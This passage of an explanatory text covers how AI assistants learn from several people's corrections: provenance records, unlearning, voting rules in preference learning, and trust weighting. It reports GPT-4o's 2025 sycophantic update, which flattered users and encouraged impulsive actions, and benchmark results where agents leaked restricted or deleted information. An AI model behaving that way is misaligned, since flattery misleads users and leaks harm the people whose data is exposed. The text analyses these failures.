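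A system can also limit a correction to one person when it stores the correction in trained weights. An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. In the common low-rank design, the system replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + B_uA_u$, where $A_u$ and $B_u$ are thin matrices trained for user $u$. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 adds 65,536, or 0.4% as many, so an office could store one for each employee.

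A *personal reward model* can be smaller still. It gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $w_u \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where everyone shares the features $\phi$ and each user has their own weights $w_u$. However, one person may give too few corrections to train it. In a comparison by Feng and colleagues, a method of this type got only 40.7% of all decisions right, against 39.4% for the frozen model. After at least eight earlier rounds of feedback, it got 51.9% right, against 40.4% for the frozen model, but only 15 people had given that much feedback.

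Updating the shared weights changes the model for everyone, including people with no connection to Chloe. This kind of update is the hardest to undo, but it makes sense for lessons that hold for all users and that someone has checked.

### What a provenance record must hold

To limit a correction or take it back, the system needs a record made when the correction arrived. For Chloe's 900, it could look like this:

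| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original signal | Thumbs-down, followed by "make it 900 words" |
| Corrector | Chloe, identified by her login |
| Time and context | 9 March, weekly report, with the draft she saw and the model version |
| Reason | She cannot attend the weekly meeting |
| Lesson inferred | "Weekly reports for Chloe run to 900 words" |
| Scope | Chloe's copy only, until the end of June |
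| Approval | None needed for her own copy |
| Descendants | Merged notes, saved templates and training runs that used the lesson |
| Status | Active |

The record needs separate entries for what Chloe said or did and the lesson the assistant inferred from it, because the assistant may have misunderstood her. Her identity has to come from her login, since anyone can type "Chloe says". The list of later changes based on her correction is easy to neglect, but without it the assistant can delete the correction and leave its effects in place.

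Permission to widen the scope needs particular care. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a *permission ledger* that lists the objects, purposes and actions a person has authorised and when the authorisation expires. The ledger changes only after consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal has been verified. By that standard, Ana doesn't consent to long reports just by reading one without complaint.

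### Taking Chloe's correction out of a written memory

Suppose the assistant ignored that narrow scope and merged Chloe's note with one from Ben, who had asked for more on methods, into a team rule that "weekly reports run to 900 words and explain the methods". If Chloe then withdrew her request in June, deleting her original note would not change the merged rule.

The assistant has to use the list of descendants to find the merged rule, then rebuild that rule from Ben's note alone, so that it says only "explain the methods". It also has to stop using the saved 900-word reports as templates, because they could preserve the length just as the hospital assistant's code preserved the rounding rule. It should then write test reports for all three people to check that the length has changed. If Ben had separately asked for 900 words, that part of the rule would stay, attributed to him.

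Some memory systems make this tracing difficult. The one in *Learning on the Job* adds a repeated lesson to the existing entry as supporting evidence, and it creates new entries by generalising from groups of related ones. This keeps the memory tidy, but withdrawing a correction then depends on links to every source.

Nor can users assume that a system will forget when they ask it to. *GateMem* (2026) tested assistants that share one memory among many people, using 91 long simulated histories from hospitals, offices, schools and households. At 2,218 points, a simulated person asked for something they were entitled to, something they were not, or something that a user had earlier told the assistant to delete. These are the office results with GPT-5.4, in percent:

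| Memory design | Legitimate requests answered | Access failures | Forgetting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 89.6 | 33.9 | 4.5 |
| Plain search | 74.0 | 29.8 | 9.5 |
| Search with access information | 76.0 | 19.9 | 6.3 |
| A-Mem, a linked set of notes | 79.2 | 31.0 | 11.7 |
| Mem0, a store of extracted facts | 40.3 | 16.4 | 14.4 |

No design did well on all three measures. Mem0 had the fewest access failures partly because it was so unhelpful. The failure rates include some answers that revealed nothing but took the wrong form, such as refusing when the assistant should have said it had no such memory. Assistants often revealed deleted information by confirming it when asked a yes-or-no question.

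The benchmark tests whether a deleted fact resurfaces in conversation. A withdrawn correction is a harder test, because the assistant could say it knows nothing about Chloe's 900-word correction and still write 900 words.

### Taking it out of trained weights

Under some learning rules, a system can subtract the change that one correction made, but this doesn't recreate what would have happened without that correction if later corrections depended on it. The mug-carrying robot, for example, raised its weight on closeness to the table by 0.2 after one push. With a record of who pushed and how much the weight changed, it could subtract 0.2, but later pushes were responses to a path that the first push had changed.

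In *Jev-DLC*, the size of each step depends on all the steps before it, so removing one of Chloe's corrections means resetting her state and replaying the others in order. The method keeps no history, to save space, so the office can do this only if it keeps its own log. A personal adapter has the same limitation, though deleting the whole adapter removes everything it learned from her.

If Chloe's correction went into the common weights, the office first needs to know whether it made any difference. The direct test is to train the model again without it and compare the two versions. *Influence estimation* tries to predict the result without retraining. A standard formula for the change in the weights is

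$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the trained weights, $\hat\theta_{-z}$ is what they would be without correction $z$, and $n$ is the number of corrections. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ shows how the training error on that correction changes as the weights change. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average error curves around the trained weights.

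For example, a model might have one weight, the default report length, trained to minimise the average of half the squared distance to each request. With requests for 200, 250 and 900 words, the weight settles at their mean, 450. For Chloe's request of 900, the gradient is $450 - 900 = -450$, and $H$ is 1. The formula predicts that removing her request would change the weight by $-450/3 = -150$ words, to 300. Retraining on only Ana's and Ben's requests gives 225. The predicted change is in the right direction but only two-thirds of the right size, because Chloe supplied a third of the data. If she had supplied one correction in a thousand, the error would be 0.1%.

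In a large model, $H$ is too big to compute exactly. It has an entry for every pair of weights, which comes to $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with eight billion weights, so practical methods have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a well-behaved minimum, which rarely happens in large networks. Influence scores are therefore more useful for finding corrections to investigate than for calculating what to subtract.

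*Machine unlearning* is meant to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data. The reliable method is to go back to a copy saved before March and repeat the later training without Chloe's correction. A developer could reduce the retraining by dividing users into ten groups in advance, training a separate adapter on each group's corrections and combining the adapters' answers. Removing Chloe's correction would then mean retraining one adapter instead of ten, although each adapter would have fewer corrections to learn from.

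Faster methods train the existing model a little further to push it away from the unwanted examples, using other examples to preserve the rest of its behaviour, but there is no general guarantee that they work. Pushing a model away from writing 900 words doesn't specify whether it should write 250 or 2,000, and may spoil long reports that other people wanted. Work on language models has mostly tried to remove facts, dangerous knowledge or copyrighted text, and researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly forgotten material with a little further training. There is even less evidence on removing corrections, and neither *Different Feedback, Different Updates* nor *Learning on the Job* tested removing one person's preference from shared weights.

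Even if the assistant perfectly unlearned Chloe's example, it could keep a bad lesson. Suppose that in April, Ana received one of the 900-word reports and told the assistant to cut it by three-quarters, to 225 words. If the assistant goes back to 250 words in June but still applies Ana's instruction, her report will be only about 60 words long. The record must therefore include the draft each person was correcting, so that after withdrawing one correction, the system can find later ones that were reactions to it.

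### The privacy cost of keeping names

A provenance record is also a lasting file on who complained, when and why. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents handle workplace information that only some colleagues may see. It used 265 scenarios, such as assigning work or discharging a patient, with every fact labelled by whether the task required it and who was allowed to know it. The simulated users were cooperative, and every task could be completed without improper disclosure.

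Across eight models and three ways of organising the agents, 79.6% to 100% of runs leaked an inappropriate fact, exposed a fact to the wrong user or missed a fact the task needed. The top of that range is partly due to the scoring, because the researchers counted every run with a single agent for all users as a failure. But even the best arrangement with a separate agent for each user failed in 79.6% of runs.

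Memory helped the agents gather necessary facts but also led them to expose more restricted ones. With GPT-5.6-Sol and one agent per user, adding private and shared memory increased the proportion of necessary facts that the agents gathered by 14 to 25 percentage points. The proportion of restricted facts exposed to the wrong users rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy. A fact counted as exposed if it leaked in any of three runs. Every agent could read the whole shared store, so the experiment tested the model's judgement about what to put there, not access rules.

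A provenance record that includes the reasons for corrections could leak private information. In the single-agent version, GPT-5.6-Sol almost never passed on personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%), but it passed on 35.7% of the private details attached to facts it needed. A reason for a correction is this second kind of detail. If Chloe explains that she needs 900 words because hospital appointments keep her away from the meeting, her sentence contains both the useful lesson and her medical history.

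Gupta and colleagues tested facts about people, not records of corrections, but both need similar precautions. The memory that the assistant searches while writing should contain only the lesson, "900 words for Chloe". Her original message and her reason should go in a restricted log that the assistant cannot search, linked to the lesson by a code. Ordinary software can enforce that restriction. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which searches of a pooled store returned other people's entries. Splitting the store, filtering by owner or checking who owned each result could each prevent this.

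Replacing names with codes gives less protection in a small group. Ana and Ben will know who "user 3" is as soon as they see a request for 900 words. It is safer to collect less and to delete the reason once nobody needs it.

If Chloe asks the office to erase everything about her, the assistant should use the record to find and withdraw her lessons before it deletes the record. Otherwise the 900-word rule could survive in a merged note or a template, with nothing left to connect it to her.

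## What does a system learn if it pools everyone's corrections?

If the office keeps one default length for its weekly report, the assistant has to turn 200, 250 and 900 into a single number. That number can depend on who corrected the assistant last and who corrects it most often, even if nobody meant to favour those people.

Suppose the default length starts at 500 words and the assistant moves it halfway toward each correction. Ana's request for 200 words brings it to 350, Ben's request for 250 brings it to 300, and Chloe's request for 900 brings it to 600. In reverse order, the same corrections bring it to 337.5. The last request has half the weight in the final number, the one before it a quarter, and the earliest an eighth. The original 500 has the remaining eighth.

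If the three of them keep correcting the default in that order, it never settles and eventually cycles through about 407, 329 and 614 words. Ana, who wants the shortest report, always finds a default of 614, and Chloe always finds one of 329.

Taking smaller and smaller steps removes the effect of order. The assistant moves all the way to the first correction, halfway to the second, a third of the way to the third and so on. Its default is then the mean of all the requests so far, which is 450 words whatever order they arrive in. But the three-hundredth correction moves the default only 1/300 of the way, so the assistant barely responds if people change their minds.

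Frequency still matters. If Chloe corrects the default three times as often as each of her colleagues, the mean becomes

$$\frac{200 + 250 + 3 \times 900}{5} = 630$$

Pooled comparisons have the same problem, because someone who rates three times as many replies supplies three times as much training data. The assistant could average each person's requests before averaging across people. That brings the default back to 450, but the assistant can do it only if it has recorded who made each request.

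It isn't obvious that the office should want this. Chloe may correct more often because she reads more of the reports. She may also correct more often because the default suits her least. The default is 450 words, which is 450 words away from the length she requested but only 250 from Ana's and 200 from Ben's. Correction counts partly measure dissatisfaction, and people who are content and stay silent get no weight.

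### The voting rule inside preference learning

When a language model learns from comparisons, the pooling is harder to see. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard method ranks replies by their Borda count, the election score that one of the drone-flying crowds used. With $n$ possible replies, the Borda count of reply $a$ amounts to its average win rate against the others:

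$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. Suppose five people compare three drafts. Three rank them X, Y, Z, and two rank them Y, Z, X.

| Draft | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers X to each of the other options, which makes X the *Condorcet winner*. Y still comes first in the pooled ranking because everyone prefers it to Z.

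The proof is short. Training adjusts each reply's score $r$ until raising or lowering it would no longer improve the fit. At that point, the win rates that the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a reply add up to the reply's actual win rates:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The left side rises with $r_a$, so a reply with a higher total of actual wins must have a higher score. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. In the example, the equation puts Y's score about 0.3 above X's and Z's about 1.2 below X's. The fitted model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer Y to X, but only 40% do.

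Y may well be the better choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas two of the five people rank X last. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable replies over divisive ones, and critics object that this rewards blandness.

A bigger worry is that including Z, which nobody ranks first, changes whether X or Y wins. Without Z, X wins by three votes to two. The result also depends on the mix of drafts people compare, because the count averages over them. X comes first if Z makes up less than a fifth of that mix. An assistant that learns from comparisons of its own drafts helps to set the mix, so if it learned to write fewer drafts like Z, X could overtake Y without anyone changing their mind.

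Adding near-copies has a similar effect, since more drafts like Z extend Y's lead. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies that resemble many others, but someone has to decide what counts as similar.

Developers can also change the rule without meaning to. Many replace split votes with the majority's answer before training, treating the minority's votes as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by their head-to-head victories. X has two victories, Y has one and Z has none, so X now comes first.

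### What pooled comparisons leave out

The Borda result describes an ideal case with unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a separate score for every reply. Even then, the ranking can differ from the one that would serve people best on average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If including the information makes each of the wealthy 80% worse off by 1 point and each of the other 20% better off by 20, the average gain is $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$ points. But answers that include it lose 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

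Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. The ranking from pooled votes matches the ranking by average benefit when people's differences behave like random noise with the same spread for every option. That is plausible for misclicks, but not for opinions about a grant that only some students need.

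A system can at least detect the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. Their data came from people who had judged some replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and the data didn't show which standard applied. An ordinary scoring model preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One of the new models preferred it for 13.4% when it judged replies by the low end of their score ranges. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

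### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It would be natural to look for a rule under which Z could not decide between X and Y. A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 limits that search. Suppose there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order. Arrow proved that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet these conditions:

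- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

The Borda count violates the condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Majority voting meets all three conditions but may not produce a consistent ranking. If three equal groups rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses such a cycle to compare training methods.

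The theorem is less of an obstacle in the office than it seems, because it assumes that people may hold any ranking at all. Each person in the office probably likes a report less the further its length is from their favourite, a pattern economists call *single-peaked* preferences. With an odd number of people, majority voting then gives a consistent ranking, and the middle request wins. Here that is Ben's request for 250 words. Ben and Chloe prefer it to anything shorter, and Ana and Ben prefer it to anything longer, so it would beat the mean of 450 by two votes to one.

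Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, or to rules that compare how strongly different people feel. It also doesn't prevent the assistant from choosing at random or writing separate reports.

### Average welfare, the worst-off user or a lottery

Designers who want to choose a rule openly can start with its objective. Let $J_i(\pi)$ measure how well a policy $\pi$, meaning a way of behaving, serves person $i$. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximise the average over $k$ people, while *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) maximises the result for whoever does worst:

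$$\max_\pi \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_i(\pi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\pi \min_i J_i(\pi)$$

A *maximal lottery* needs no measure of how well anyone does. It picks a reply at random, using probabilities $p$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p,\; y' \sim q}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } q$$

In other words, no other way of choosing replies, random or not, would win more than half of the comparisons against it. If some reply beats every rival head-to-head, the lottery always picks that one. For the weekly report, the rules give different lengths:

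| Rule | Objective | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Average welfare, if the harm grows with distance | Smallest total distance from the requests | 250 |
| Average welfare, if the harm grows with squared distance | Smallest total squared distance | 450 |
| Worst-off user | Smallest distance for the person furthest away | 550 |
| Maximal lottery | No length beats it in a majority vote | 250 |

Average welfare gives two answers because it depends on how much an extra hundred words bothers each person, and comparisons don't show that. Halpern and colleagues measure the worst-case loss by *distortion*, the best possible average reward divided by the one obtained. People's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a number $\eta$ sets how reliably people pick the reply they like better. When $\eta$ is large, standard RLHF can have a distortion of at least about $\eta$, and possibly as much as a multiple of $\eta^2$.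 A maximal lottery keeps distortion to about $\eta/2$, and no rule that uses only one comparison per person can do better. The bound gets worse as people become more reliable, because someone who always picks the better reply reveals nothing about how much better it is.

The worst-off rule protects minorities but can give one person enormous influence. In the table, Ben's request makes no difference, and every 100 words that Chloe adds to hers lengthen the report by 50. If Chloe were worse off, the rule would also choose a tiny benefit to her over a large one to Ana and Ben. Applying the rule therefore requires a way to compare different people's satisfaction. The *MaxMin-RLHF* experiment trained a model to satisfy one preference for positive text and another for concise text, and the model managed both. Those preferences are compatible, so the experiment didn't test the hardest case, in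 which requests conflict directly, such as one for a 200-word report and another for a 900-word report.

Information about who said what would help with either objective. Halpern and colleagues describe two populations, one indifferent between two replies and the other split evenly between strong opposing views. If each person makes only one comparison, both populations produce a 50–50 result. Under some assumptions about the form of people's preferences, two comparisons from each person are enough to tell such populations apart. But the system has to know that both comparisons came from the same person, which anonymous pooling makes impossible.

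*Nash learning from human feedback* aims to produce maximal lotteries. It trains a model against versions of itself, with each version trying to write replies that people prefer to the other's. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a model trained on preferences over three colours that formed a cycle learned to name each colour about 33% of the time. The paper also cites a proof that maximal lotteries are the only random rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions as adapted to random choices.

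However, the lottery does not share influence fairly. Suppose 45% of people rank three formats A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 20% rank them C, A, B. The maximal lottery picks A 60% of the time, C 30%, and B only 10%, even though 35% of people like B best. Without a cycle, the minority has even less influence. If 60% of people prefer one of two formats, the lottery picks it every week.

### Choosing a rule by its properties

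Another approach is to list the properties a rule should have and look for a rule that has them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a system in which a "jury" of personal reward models ranks several candidate replies and elects one. Freedman chose instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first preferences, because adding a near-copy of a reply does not change the outcome. This matters because language models often produce clusters of similar replies. Freedman also compared it with the Borda count, a version of the Copeland rule and a simple count of first preferences. All of these rules except the Borda count choose X from drafts X, Y and Z.

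A voting rule may lose its properties when a model has to learn it. An ideal Borda count never ranks a reply below one that everyone likes less. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model can make this mistake if it scores replies by a weighted sum of fixed features. One set of weights has to fit every comparison, and the best overall fit can get a comparison wrong even when everyone agrees on it.

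For a weekly report, fairness over time may matter most. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) gives an example in which half of the annotators prefer the most concise reply, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious. If the most popular reply wins every time, a model trained on the winners reflects only half of the annotators. Under a proportional rule, a group of $s$ people out of $n$ that agrees in $k$ rounds should get an outcome acceptable to at least one of its members in at least $ks/n$ rounds, rounded down. Over twelve weekly reports, Chloe would get at least four that she finds acceptable.

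A rule's guarantees depend on how much information it has about future rounds. Hazon and colleagues count each person's top few choices as acceptable, with the same cutoff for everyone. If a group agrees in every round, a rule that uses only the number of rounds in advance can guarantee the group its share. If the group agrees in only some rounds, a rule that receives preferences one round at a time can't guarantee it even one acceptable outcome. Without the number of rounds, a rule can't guarantee one even to a group that always agrees. An office assistant has no final report, but it could treat every twelve weeks as a separate series. Having people take turns deciding also comes close to proportional shares, although the reports would keep changing length, which might confuse a client.

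A robot that ranks paths by weighted features may need one fixed set of weights. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine people's weights into one set. Suppose 60% of people want a robot to carry mugs close to the table and 40% want exactly the opposite. Ordinary averaging produces a rule that always agrees with the majority. Baharav and colleagues instead treat each set of weights as a direction and choose the direction with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's. In this example, that direction is 72° from the majority's and 108° from the minority's. Two rules agree on a fraction $1 - \text{angle}/180°$ of random pairs of paths, so the compromise agrees with the majority 60% of the time and with the minority 40%.

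This *angular mean* provably gives each group at least its proportional share in the long run if the options vary equally in every direction. But in the mug example, it does so by putting most of the weight on features that neither side cares about, which works much like tossing a weighted coin. On three real datasets, people's weights were so similar that every rule tested was proportional. The angular mean did much better than ordinary averaging only when the researchers selected subsets of people who disagreed more.

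### When copying people isn't enough

Robots often learn from what people do instead of from comparisons. An *assistance game* is a model of a robot that works for someone whose goals it doesn't know at first. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to $N$ people with private rewards $R_1, \dots, R_N$. The robot tries to maximise a combination $W(R_1, \dots, R_N)$, such as their sum or the smallest of them. The designers have to choose $W$, so the game doesn't determine what is fair.

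In a simple version, people take turns choosing from a list of options. The robot sees their choices but not how satisfied they are. Later it takes over and commits to one option. With only one person, who always picks their favourite, the robot can copy that choice and lose nothing. With several people, Fickinger and colleagues proved that the loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

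Suppose Ana gets a reward of 0.51 from a 200-word report and 0.49 from a short summary followed by the details. Chloe gets 0.51 from a 900-word report and 0.49 from the same combined version. Each gets nothing from the other's favourite. Ana always chooses the short report and Chloe the long one, so the assistant never learns, however many of these choices it sees, that the combined version would give them a total reward of 0.98. It adopts one of the favourites, which gives them a total of 0.51, a loss of 0.47 on every report.

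Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the robot carry out a person's choice only if that person has not made it before, and that it occasionally choose at random. This encourages people to reveal their second and third choices, so Ana and Chloe would both soon ask for the combined version. With $M$ options, the best possible total reward is then at most a multiple of $\sqrt{M \log M}$ times what the robot achieves. The drawback is that people sometimes have to accept their second or third choice while the robot learns.

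A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, stresses that people with different goals may have a reason to mislead the robot. The office example above assumes that they have no such reason.

### Learning while preferences change

Theorists measure online learners by *regret*, the total lost compared with the best possible behaviour. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. Whether that is possible with several correctors depends on what theorists assume about how the correctors disagree.

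Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider $M$ sources that each compare two behaviours in each of $K$ rounds. One ideal objective determines the correct probability of each answer. A source may deviate from these probabilities, but its deviations can add up to at most $\omega$ over all rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their method has a regret of

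$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$$

and no method can do better in the worst case. Treating every answer as unbiased can bring a regret of $\omega\sqrt{K}$. With 10,000 rounds, four sources and $\omega = 20$, the formulas give 70 for their method and 2,000 for naive pooling. Adding sources reduces only the first term, because more people can average out random error but not a lasting bias.

The assumption of one ideal objective fits the office poorly. If Chloe's answers differ from the supposed ideal by 0.1 in every round, her deviations add up to 1,000 after 10,000 rounds and keep growing. The guarantee then allows a constant loss per round. The guarantee also treats her wishes as error, although the dispute is about whose wishes should define the ideal.

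Other results deal with people who change their minds. *PEARL* (2026) considers a system that stops learning after $T_0$ interactions, when a fraction $f$ of its users reverse their preferences. If each interaction with one of these users costs at least $\bar{\Delta}$ on average, the regret by interaction $T$ is at least

$$f\,(T - T_0)\,\bar{\Delta}$$

If 20% of users change their minds and the system loses half a point on each of their interactions, it loses at least 100 points over 1,000 interactions. *PEARL*'s adaptive method replaces this growing loss with a fixed loss for each change. *ATLAS* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for language models trained to stay close to a reference model. In a simplified setting with a fixed list of possible replies, regularly updating the reference can shrink the average loss, whereas a fixed reference can leave a permanent bias.

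*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) allows preferences to change arbitrarily from round to round, but when the target is the Condorcet winner, it assumes that the same option matches or beats every other in every round. This assumption excludes an office that first favours short reports and later long ones. The paper also analyses the Borda target, which doesn't need the assumption because a Borda winner always exists.

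Freedman's jury is a more practical way to handle shifting values. Its personal reward models share a fixed set of features. When values shift, developers ask new participants a small set of questions, fit only their weights and add them to the jury. A sliding-window version keeps only recent cohorts, and Freedman proves a bound on how far it can fall behind. She tested the system on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, so its performance with real people is unknown. Fixing the features could also cause problems if people start to care about something no feature represents.

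### When everyone's approval points the wrong way

All these rules use people's feedback as a guide to what the system should do. In April 2025, OpenAI found that pooled approval can be misleading even when people mostly agree and nobody is attacking the system.

On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were geared too much towards pleasing people. They flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

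The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, so the new signal probably made the problem worse. The company did not isolate how much each change contributed. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

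The tests before release didn't stop the update. Results from OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user response, and later called that decision wrong. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so it was poorly suited to revealing that those ratings were misleading.

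A fairer voting rule would probably not have prevented this. If most people rate replies that agree with them higher, the Borda count, average welfare and a maximal lottery would all favour agreement. The worst-off rule would too, if it measured satisfaction by the same ratings. The ratings recorded how people felt about a reply when they read it, not whether they were glad a month later that they had followed its advice. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and treat problems such as sycophancy as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

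## Can the system work out whose corrections to trust?

Giving Ana, Ben and Chloe equal weight is a reasonable starting point if they want different things. But some corrections are claims about the world, and one of the three may be better informed. The assistant should then rely more on that person, if it can find out who that is.

### When the answer comes out later

Suppose that before each weekly report goes out, all three estimate the chance that the client will send it back for more detail. A few days later, once the outcome is known, the assistant can score each estimate by its squared error. If the client sends the report back, an estimate of 80% has a loss of $(1-0.8)^2 = 0.04$, and an estimate of 40% has a loss of $(1-0.4)^2 = 0.36$.

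*Multiplicative weights* is a standard way to turn these losses into influence. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and after each round the system multiplies each weight by a number that depends on the loss:

$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\,(1 - \eta\,\ell_i^t)$$

Here $w_i^t$ is the weight of person $i$ in round $t$, $\ell_i^t$ is that person's loss, and $\eta$ sets how severe the penalty is. The system's estimate is the weighted average of everyone's estimates.

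Suppose two correctors, Ana and Ben, have losses of 0.04 and 0.36 every week, and $\eta$ is 0.5. Each week, the system multiplies Ana's weight by 0.98 and Ben's by 0.82. After five weeks, Ana has 71% of the total weight. After 20 weeks, her weight is $0.98^{20} = 0.668$ and Ben's is $0.82^{20} = 0.019$, so she has about 97%.

Legion also changed people's weights over time, but it gave more weight to those who agreed with the crowd. Under multiplicative weights, a person who is alone in being right gains influence relative to everyone else.

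### Making honesty pay

People who know that the system is scoring them may change what they report. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, designed a version of multiplicative weights for this situation. In each round, $N$ labelers see $m$ prompts, each with two replies. A labeler has a private estimate of the chance that the first reply is the better one, and reports a number from 0 to 1 that may differ from it. The system combines the reports using the current weights and trains the language model on the result. It then puts the model into use and learns from customers' experience which reply was really better. The new weights are

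$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(r_{ij} - p_j)^2\right)$$

where $r_{ij}$ is labeler $i$'s report on prompt $j$, $p_j$ is 1 if the first reply turned out better and 0 if the second did, and $\alpha$ plays the role of $\eta$. Hao and Duan assume that each labeler wants the largest possible total weight over all rounds.

Honesty pays because of the square. If a labeler believes that the first reply is better with probability $b$ and reports $r$, the loss they expect is

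$$b(1-r)^2 + (1-b)r^2 = (r-b)^2 + b(1-b)$$

The labeler can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when $r = b$. A labeler who is 70% sure expects a loss of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

Other penalties can encourage exaggeration. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) showed that if the loss is the plain distance between the report and the outcome, the best strategy is to claim certainty in whichever outcome seems more likely. The person who is 70% sure would then expect a loss of 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%.

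Hao and Duan also proved a bound on regret, measured here against the best single labeler. With a suitable $\alpha$, it is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

after $T$ rounds. The proof tracks the sum of all the weights. Whenever the system's estimate is bad, the labelers behind it lose weight and the sum shrinks. But the sum can never fall below the weight of the best labeler, which shrinks slowly. The system therefore can't do much worse than that labeler for long. By contrast, with a simple average of the reports, the regret can keep growing in proportion to $T$.

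For three people and 100 weekly reports, the bound is about 22, or 0.22 a week. That is a weak guarantee, because a system that always answered 50% would lose only 0.25 a week. After 10,000 rounds, the bound falls to 0.02 per round. Multiplicative weights often does much better than the bound, as it did with Ana and Ben, but an office may not produce enough reports for the guarantee to be useful. The bound is also relative to the best person available, so if all three are badly informed, the system may be too.

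The mechanism needs $p_j$ before it can update anyone's weight. In the simulations, Hao and Duan generated both the labelers' preferences and the right answers at random. This tested the formula, but not whether it leads real people to be honest or whether customers agree on which reply is better.

The honesty result also depends on labelers caring only about their weight. Hao and Duan give the example of weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain influence. Roughgarden and Schrijvers suggest that forecasters may instead turn a 5% chance into 25% because people dislike being surprised by rain. A forecaster with that motive might accept a lower weight, and Chloe might too if overstating the client's demands this week gets her the long report she wants. Kleine Buening and colleagues study people who, like Chloe, care about what the trained model does. They look for strategyproof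 rules, under which nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting.

### A share of the influence

Hao and Duan's proof has a gap even if people care only about influence. It covers a labeler's raw weight, but the labeler's influence on the average depends on their share of the total weight. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that honest reports may not maximise that share.

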